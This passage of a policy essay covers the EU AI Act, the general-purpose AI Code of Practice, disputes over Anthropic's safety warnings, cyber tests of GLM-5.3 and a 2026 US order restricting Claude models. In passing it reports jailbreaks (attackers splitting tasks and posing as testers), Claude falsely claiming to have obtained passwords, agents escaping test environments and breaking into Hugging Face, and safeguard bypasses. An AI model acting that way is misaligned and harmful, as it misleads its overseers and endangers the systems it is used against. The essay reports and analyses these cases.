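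Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a downloaded model normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the model's original training compute. For Llama 3.1 that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or further training on some 5 trillion tokens. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so hobbyists who do it have no duties as providers. The Commission explains that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold would change the risks, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. As under SB 1047, the company that publishes the weights has to consider what strangers could do with them using little compute.

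### The negotiations of 2023

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, regulated AI mainly according to its use, much as LeCun and Ng would have wanted. Member states began adding provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the idea of regulating models did not come from the warnings of 2023. But the warnings did reach the people negotiating the law. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the Act answered the pause letter with their own, saying they shared some of its concerns and promising rules for very powerful AI. That September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the Parliament.

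Two months later, the rules for models nearly collapsed. At a technical meeting on 9 November, some member states opposed any regulation of foundation models, another name for large general-purpose models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), an article from a law firm, attributes the change in position to Germany, France and Italy, which were under pressure from national AI companies. Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were the most worried about excessive regulation.

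The three governments then proposed codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, instead of prescriptive duties, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported that developers would publish technical sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. The law itself would focus on AI systems and their uses.

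This was close to LeCun's position, and he had tried to influence the Act before. In June 2023 he and executives of more than 150 companies complained in an open letter that the Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly in November that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than models. His company could also call on Cédric O, a former French digital affairs minister. On the other side, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to object to self-regulation.

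In December the negotiators compromised on binding duties for models, with the exemptions for open source and the stricter tier for systemic risk. The preamble to the final Act mentions models that copy themselves and problems of keeping AI under human control, dangers that Bengio and Hinton had stressed. But systemic risk is broader than extinction and includes serious effects on public health, security and fundamental rights.

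The lobbying also complicates the usual picture of sincere scientists whose warnings serve large companies. Mistral, a company known for open weights, used its government contacts to resist rules for models, and three of the EU's largest governments supported its position. In February 2024, with Microsoft as a partner, Mistral launched its most capable model as a closed product, which the open-source exemption would not have covered. Mistral may well have believed in openness the previous November, but it also had a commercial interest in light rules for closed models.

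### Bengio and the Code of Practice

The Act states its duties for the most capable models in general terms and leaves the details to a code of practice. Following the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the final text to 13 independent experts, with contributions from more than 1,000 interested parties. The Commission's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, the second with identifying and assessing systemic risk, the third with reducing that risk by technical means, and the fourth with governing it within a company. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) names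 Bengio as chair of the third group. Matthias Samwald chaired the second, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the fourth.

Bengio was therefore one of several authors. The code's safety and security chapter combined all three groups' work on systemic risk, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for models, coordinated the discussions. He began this work after the Act had become law, so he did not set the threshold or decide that open models above it should lose their exemptions. But he helped determine what a developer has to do once its model crosses the threshold, which may matter just as much to an open developer.

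Under the chapter, a developer decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable, tests the model, and releases it only if the risks fall within that level. The dangers it must consider include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning, to the extent that the manner of release requires. Fine-tuning can remove trained refusals, so a developer must keep the weights private unless it can show that the model is acceptably safe without refusals, perhaps because it never learned the dangerous material or because other tools can already do the same things.

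Some provisions take account of open release. The duty to secure a model's weights ends once the developer makes them public, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download. That exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little. It resembles the marginal-risk test that the US NTIA applied to open models, although the code applies it to theft and not directly to publication.

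Other requirements are more organisational. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must decide who oversees its systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that this management works. It must then give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. A large closed company probably has most of this already, while a small laboratory that publishes a very capable model might have to create it, although the Commission also invokes the principle of proportionality.

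The response from open developers was mixed. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies most worried about the rules in 2023, both signed the code of practice. Meta refused, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers, a significant absence because many of the best open-weight models come from China. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community guide, treats the law as something to comply with and begins with the full and partial exemptions available. It offers practical help without endorsing the code, but its tone is far less alarmed than LeCun's prediction of the end of open-source AI.

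*European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that several members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and to the code's provisions on assessing and reducing risk. One of them, Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that model providers had "obtained important concessions". If so, Bengio's role as chair of a drafting group did not stop companies from weakening the code.

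### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's other official role, on the International AI Safety Report, is meant to keep him out of policy. Governments commissioned the report after the Bletchley summit to get a common account of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might manage them. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than a hundred experts contributed to the second, with an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and international organisations.

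The 2026 edition describes much the same benefits and dangers of open release as the two sides in this dispute. For example, it notes that open weights help people with few resources and that misuse is harder to trace outside a monitored service. LeCun could accept all of this and still oppose every restriction, because the passage does not weigh the benefits against the dangers.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations. It may describe staged release or tests by outside experts, and the evidence for each, but it leaves governments to decide whether to require them. The first edition likewise described an "evidence dilemma" without resolving it. If governments act early, their measures may prove unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. Bengio himself had argued in 2023 that the stakes were too high to wait.

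This separation holds better for the report's text than for its chair. When the first edition came out in January 2025, Bengio was also drafting European rules, and less than six months earlier he had campaigned for SB 1047. Readers who distrust the policies he supports may suspect that his views influenced which evidence the report emphasizes. The range of contributors makes such influence less likely, and the first edition also discussed the concentration of the AI market, LeCun's main worry. Still, critics would have had less reason for suspicion if the chair had taken no public position on legislation.

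### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish model providers during the first year. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model, though for an open-weight model this would only stop official downloads.

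On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The first test of the new powers concerned two closed companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes, that the Commission asked them how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since.

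The Commission may struggle to do much more. According to New York Times reporting summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. In November, Stuart Russell joined an open letter urging European leaders to enforce the rules fully, if necessary by fining companies and removing models from the market. The signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

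There is no public sign that the Commission has blocked the release of an open-weight model. It is harder to say whether the Act has led a company to withhold one, but Meta is the most plausible example. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of its newest model, Muse Spark 1.3. The next month Meta released a different model, Muse Spark Open, and kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that "because of both safety and capabilities" Meta would generally not open-source its most powerful models.

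Wang did not mention the Act. Constantin (2026) makes the link in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, observing that the company's policy matches the split that the open-source exemption rewards. But the Act imposes the same formal duties on closed and open models above the threshold, so Meta doesn't escape them by keeping Muse Wonder closed. A model weaker than Muse Wonder may also still exceed 10^25 operations. The Act may have made closing the best model more attractive, since a closed model's risks are easier to manage after release. But Meta also had a commercial reason to keep its best work from competitors, and its decision applied well beyond Europe.

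An earlier case has a clearer connection to European law. In 2024, Meta refused to release its multimodal (image and text) Llama models in the EU, and later licences excluded European users from them. Axios reported at the time that the dispute was over data protection and the use of Europeans' data for training, not the AI Act. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (July 2026) reported on research that attributed delays to the same body of law. Europeans can lose access to an open model because of privacy rules that long predate the pioneers' warnings.

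### The four questions in Europe

European officials quoted the pioneers' warnings and gave one of them, Yoshua Bengio, a part in the drafting. No American case shows as direct a link between a scientist's public position and an official role. The resulting rules have also taken effect. They are lighter for small open models than for closed ones. For the largest models, the rules are formally the same but harder for open models to meet, and they apply from a tenth of the compute that California requires.

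It is less certain how much of this burden comes from the warnings. Member states were already working on rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, and the copyright duties have other origins. The warnings probably helped keep the stricter tier in the Act despite opposition from three powerful governments. Bengio's own contribution is easier to identify. It lies in the code's technical safeguards, though an open developer who rejects the code can propose different safeguards to the Commission.

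## Accusations that Anthropic uses safety warnings against rivals, 2025 and 2026

Unlike Hinton and Bengio, Dario Amodei has models to sell. He trained as a physicist, worked on speech recognition at Baidu in a laboratory led by Andrew Ng, and then helped run research at OpenAI, where he co-wrote the papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left to co-found Anthropic in 2021 and became its chief executive. When he warns about powerful AI, he is both a scientist who helped develop it and the head of a company that makes its money from closed models, so he could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger in Yandle's terms.

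LeCun had accused the academics of inadvertently helping lobbyists. He and others accuse Anthropic of frightening people on purpose. This accusation is more serious and needs better evidence, because even a company that believes its own warnings can profit from them.

### Sacks and Clark's essay

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He described a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and sees only clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, the light is on and the creatures are real, and he admitted that he was deeply afraid. He gave rather mild practical advice, which was that people worried about jobs, children's safety or misbehaving systems should force the companies to publish what they knew about these problems.

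David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

Amodei replied a week later in a public statement. He argued that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also said that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies from its strictest requirements, and that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard to a collection of state laws.

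The point about customers is weaker than it looks, because a company in Anthropic's position could well want many start-ups that pay to build apps on its models and few that publish competing ones. The point about SB 53 is better because it concerns the text of a rule. Sacks also overstated Anthropic's influence. State legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills in 2025, and many covered matters such as deepfakes and hiring that had little to do with Clark's fears.

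### LeCun's reply to Senator Murphy

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The attackers got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the operation into innocent-looking tasks and posing as a security firm. Claude also made things up, for instance claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

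Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, responded on X that AI would destroy us unless regulation became a national priority. LeCun told Murphy that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". He wrote that these people were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence".

Some security specialists shared LeCun's doubts about the study. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as addresses and file signatures, that other defenders use to check such a report and look for the same intruders. But the study's contents do not fit LeCun's account of its purpose well. The attackers used Anthropic's own closed model, and the company had to admit that its safeguards had failed. Someone inventing a story to discredit open models would surely have blamed an open model. Murphy did not mention open models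 either.

The incident can support either side of the dispute over open release. Anthropic noticed the attack and closed the accounts, which nobody could have done if the group had been running a downloaded model on its own machines. But Anthropic noticed only after some of the intrusions had worked.

### Ng and the limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Ng objected to Anthropic's own limits on using Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, to build rival models.

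A company can impose such limits without persuading lawmakers that AI is dangerous. Sellers of closed models have long barred customers from using their services to develop competitors, for obvious commercial reasons. These terms can slow down an open developer who wants a strong model's help with code or training data, but they do not stop anyone from publishing weights. They are therefore good evidence that Anthropic protects its position, but almost no evidence about whether it believes its warnings. If a company defends such a limit on safety grounds, one test is whether it would lift the limit for a rival with equally good safeguards. If it would not, competition is probably the better explanation.

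Ng soon widened the complaint. In *when guardrails go wrong*, he wrote that open models had almost caught up and that proprietary providers were therefore "dramatically accelerating their lobbying efforts" against them. His example was the break-in at Hugging Face that July by OpenAI's agents. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, explains that Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with an open model because its questions set off the closed models' security filters. This is a real drawback of the filters, but it doesn't show that their makers designed them to obstruct defenders.

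The lobbying is harder to document. A source close to the Trump administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies ask the administration to ban open-weight models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, repeated the claim. If Anthropic were among those asking, its July 2026 public statement that it seeks no such ban would be misleading. But the source is anonymous, did not name Anthropic, and did not specify whether the laboratories themselves or only their allies make the requests.

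### LeCun's post of November 2026

On 22 November 2026 LeCun shared a video of Amodei testifying before Congress and called his stance "medieval obscurantism". According to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), LeCun also wrote that Amodei had been exaggerating the dangers of AI since GPT-2, with the single aim of making open models illegal and keeping control for himself. In the replies he described the people around Amodei as a messianic cult that wanted to save humanity from itself.

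The video was more than three years old and came from the Senate hearing of 25 July 2023, at which Bengio and Russell also testified. Amodei told the senators that a company which releases a model openly gives up control over its users and over what the model will do, and that this was leading somewhere very dangerous. The point about control describes open weights in a way LeCun could accept, but the warning about danger was a forecast, since Amodei also said at the hearing that the open models of the time posed fairly limited risks.

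LeCun's account of Amodei's motives had changed within weeks. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reported that LeCun had called Amodei "deluded" in an interview with Fortune at the start of October and blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and worries a great deal about AI. Amodei denies being an adherent. Someone who is deluded believes his own warnings. He may still want control, perhaps all the more because he trusts nobody else with the technology, but he isn't making up the danger to get it. We can't tell which description is right from a desire to restrict open models, because a sincere believer and a schemer would both want that.

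### What happened with GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019. It published only a much smaller version at first, citing concerns about malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and automated abuse. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. Newspapers turned this into a claim that the model was too dangerous to release. Amodei helped lead OpenAI's research, and Clark, then its policy director, did much of the explaining.

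OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, it worked with outside researchers who studied possible misuse. In a test by a Cornell group, people rated the credibility of the text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The last increase, 0.19 points, was less than a third of the previous one. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had meanwhile built and published a model the same size as the full version, so withholding OpenAI's any longer would have achieved little.

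LeCun is right that the fears about GPT-2 were too great, since nobody flooded the internet with its fake news. As 观察者网 points out, New Scientist called the fears excessive the day after the announcement, because people had been faking things for years without GPT-2. The Cornell scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because they measured whether readers found a passage believable, not whether a propagandist could change anyone's mind with thousands of such passages.

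The rest of his claim, that OpenAI was beginning a campaign to make open models illegal, does not follow. In February 2019 OpenAI was a non-profit with no language model on sale, so it had no such product to protect from open competitors. It asked for no law, and nine months later it published the full weights on a schedule it had set itself.

OpenAI's decision in 2020 to keep GPT-3 closed and sell access to it supports LeCun better than its handling of GPT-2 does. By then, safety and revenue were both reasons to keep a model closed, so outsiders could no longer tell which had motivated OpenAI. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-3 as well as GPT-2. The industry may have learned from GPT-2 that a company can withhold a model and call that responsible, but GPT-2 is poor evidence that Amodei intended this.

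### The report on GLM-5.3

Anthropic's most direct criticism of a particular open model came in September 2026 and concerned GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders that April because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. They found that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but that defenders could also benefit.

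Anthropic was criticising a free competitor, and the comparison with Claude could serve as marketing, so independent evidence matters more than usual here.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks so that vetted security partners could evaluate the model first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in Ng's newsletter, judged that the launch lent credibility to both sides of the debate. A company that wants to publish its model has no obvious reason to invent an argument against publishing it, but claiming that a model is good at hacking also advertises it, as with Mythos.

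The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own assessment on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's report, and rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

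The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular is not a complete outsider, since it has tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it also published findings that make GLM-5.3 look less impressive. In a separate exercise on finding flaws in open-source code, the model had reconstructed code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so it may have recognised some of the answers. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

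These tests support Anthropic's claims about capability, but the figures on safeguards are less informative than they look. Refusals are so easy to remove from open weights that even if GLM-5.3 had refused every harmful request at release, it would have delayed a competent attacker only briefly. If poor safeguards are the problem, better training won't fix it, and the finding becomes an argument against publishing such a model at all. Open-source advocates have reason to read it that way, whatever Anthropic says about bans. The contrast with Claude is also limited, because although Claude withstood the simple techniques in these tests, the attackers in 2025 had persuaded an earlier version to help them by pretending to be security testers.

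The marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.3 depends on what attackers could already use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025. Attackers already had a fairly good open model, and GLM-5.3 gave them a better one sooner.

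A little over a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who defends open models, wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed", and that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical software flaws that people called Black October followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He cited a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. He thought the test also showed how many steps separate an exploit from serious harm, since a criminal still has to get people to visit the site.

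The wave of disclosed flaws doesn't settle the argument, because defenders use the same models to search for flaws, and somebody may be about to repair the ones disclosed. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, had already accepted most of Anthropic's premises that July. He wrote that attackers prefer open models, which nobody monitors, and can retrain them to be more useful than closed ones. He still rejected the restriction that Anthropic's critics suspect it of wanting. He wanted American companies to release more open models, partly because defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power, and partly because he thought abandoning the market for open models was risky.

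### Profit and invention

Like any seller of closed models, Anthropic would gain from a rule against powerful open ones. But critics would need evidence beyond this commercial interest to show that the company invented the danger, such as internal messages in which its staff doubt their own warnings, or repeat tests by outsiders that don't find the claimed abilities.

Outside tests have supported Anthropic's warnings about cyberattacks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos solved one of the British institute's two simulated networks in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), leaders from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of America, Britain, Canada, Australia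 and New Zealand, warned in June that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. None of these leaders sells a language model. Anthropic may still exaggerate how much harm will follow, which no benchmark measures, and these results don't confirm its fears about biology or loss of control.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay prompted by Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, criticizes him from the opposite side. It praises his account of AI's dangers but argues that people like him give too little weight to open models. If his only aim were to outlaw those models, he would presumably have emphasized them more.

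Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. It helped to weaken SB 1047 and never fully endorsed it. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as too blunt, and suggested a federal requirement to publish safety practices. The same month Clark criticised New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the most powerful models, because he thought its fines could endanger smaller companies. Its sponsor replied that the bill did not apply to them. Anthropic then supported SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks like the one it already had. That requirement is convenient for Anthropic, and fits Yandle's account of self-interested support for regulation, but it places little burden on open developers.

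Anthropic's lobbying for tighter American controls on selling advanced chips to China gives critics a stronger example, though they mention it less often. Chinese companies train many of the best open-weight models, and the controls make training harder for some of Anthropic's most troublesome competitors. But the controls apply equally to Chinese companies that keep their models closed, and the American government introduced them in 2022 for military reasons, before Anthropic had released a product.

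### Answers to the four questions

Amodei, who issued warnings, is a scientist but a less independent witness than Hinton or Bengio. Clark is a former journalist. Murphy used the 2025 report to call for regulation, while Sacks, who had far more influence over federal policy at the time, used Clark's essay to attack Anthropic. CAISI examined GLM-5.3 before Anthropic published anything about the model.

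None of the four exchanges led to a rule that restricts open weights. SB 53 took effect but still lets developers publish open weights, and the government's order of June 2026 concerned Anthropic's own models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. Anthropic's report appeared a month later, too late to affect the release.

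## The June 2026 access order and the July 2026 open-weights letter

For eighteen days in June 2026, the American government restricted access to powerful closed AI models. The Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence before letting any foreigner use its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Some open-source advocates feared that the government would restrict their models next. Six weeks later, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models.

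### How the order worked

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations that defend software. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to export either model, re-export it or transfer it within a country. The requirement covered every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export".

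Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), Reuters obtained the letter and reported that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason.

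The department had never used its powers in this way. An earlier rule had covered model weights, but not models themselves. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that a foreigner who uses software on somebody else's computers, without receiving the technology or source code, has not imported anything. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it. Concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence does not obviously justify requiring licences for Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

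Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". One objection was that it may violate free speech protections, because American courts have treated published computer code as protected expression. That objection would be stronger if the department barred someone from publishing weights, since Anthropic had published no code and was only selling access.

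Lutnick's order took effect at once. It did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. By about ten that evening, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

The department eased its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let selected partners use Mythos 5. On 30 June it wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks. It also offered government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

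### The Amazon report

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during an unrelated call with White House officials, as Herrera and Nolan recount in *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which does not name the companies.

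Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said Anthropic received a call at one o'clock giving it 90 minutes to pull the model, with no details of the threat.

The Amazon researchers' method seems to have been modest. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), they essentially asked the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7, a predecessor of the open-weight Kimi K3, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told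 Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. This evidence is somewhat weaker because Anthropic chose both the tests and the expert.

If Anthropic is right, the marginal risk was close to zero, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. But officials had a better reason for concern than the report itself. Anthropic described the model without its safeguards as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and someone who finds a small hole in the safeguards may later find a large one. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer knows how to build.

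Such a standard would burden open developers much more than the order burdened Anthropic. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic could apply this filter to every user at once, but someone running a downloaded model can leave it out. If the government required unbreakable safeguards for every model as capable as Mythos 5, it would in effect ban their open release, even if the rule never mentioned open weights.

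### Whose warning contributed

Bengio had warned about Mythos in April, but neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan mention him, Hinton or Russell in their accounts of the order. The order was nearly the opposite of the international cooperation Bengio had called for, since Lutnick shut out allied governments and foreign companies, many of which had been asking for Mythos so they could find flaws in their own systems.

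Anthropic's warnings are a more likely influence. The company had said repeatedly that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous for general release. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. The government did not have to rely on Anthropic's warnings alone, since the company had worked with American security agencies on the April release.

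Officials had other grievances. Anthropic had given them a list of 111 additional organisations that were to receive Mythos, then added about 50 more after officials had approved it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links with China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic since the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons.

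The episode counts against the claim that Anthropic frightens officials for profit. The company had filed to go public, and it lost its two best products for more than two weeks while its rivals kept theirs. This does not refute the claim, because a lobbying campaign can backfire. LeCun's milder charge from 2023, that people who warn about AI give ammunition to those who want to restrict it, fits the facts better. Officials who distrusted Anthropic seem to have believed what it said about its model and acted on it in a way the company had not wanted.

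David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, had little reason to be pleased with the outcome either. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Sacks had kept it voluntary and free of licensing because he thought licences would let the biggest laboratories capture the rules. Ten days later, the administration required one of those laboratories to obtain a licence. Someone familiar with the matter told Axios that this was "a de-facto licensing regime", since no company would now risk offending the White House. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

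### LeCun in Paris and New York

The week after the order, at the Paris technology fair VivaTech, LeCun compared it to banning the printing press, which had let everyone read the Bible and spread knowledge. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, as Kitson (2026) reports in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*. He was defending public access to the products of a company he dislikes. At the same fair, he accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

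LeCun developed the comparison on 23 June in a keynote at the United Nations in New York for a week of events on open source. He told the delegates that limiting access to AI for security reasons was "akin to medieval obscurantism", according to the transcript *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He used the phrase again in November, against Amodei.

A printing press copies what somebody has already written, and LeCun thinks language models are similar because they mostly store knowledge and repeat it. In the same speech, however, he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he said that they can "invent new things a little bit". Finding software flaws is part of coding, and Mythos had found unknown flaws in open-source programs that human experts had been examining for decades. The comparison is therefore weakest for the ability that alarmed the government, and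 stronger for the ordinary things people could no longer do with Fable 5.

In the conversation that followed, which the United Nations published as an automatic transcript, LeCun was asked how countries should balance risk and openness. On cyberattacks, he said everything depended on whether the good guys were faster, smarter and more numerous than the bad guys. He answered "almost certainly yes", then immediately changed it to "certainly yes", but gave no evidence. He made a better point about biological weapons, saying that a recipe is relatively easy to get but that making a weapon from it is incredibly complicated, particularly for someone who wants to survive the attempt.

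He also called language models "intrinsically unsafe" because somebody can always find a prompt that gets around their training. Anthropic had been telling the government much the same thing that month. LeCun was less worried because he doesn't think these models are clever enough to be very dangerous.

LeCun was a little more conciliatory than he had been in 2023. He said that the dangers of misuse and of closing off AI "should be weighed against each other", and that this was where he disagreed with "my dear friend Yoshua Bengio". According to LeCun, Bengio worries in particular about what AI companies will do for profit. LeCun wasn't sure Bengio was right about this, but thought open platforms would solve the problem anyway.

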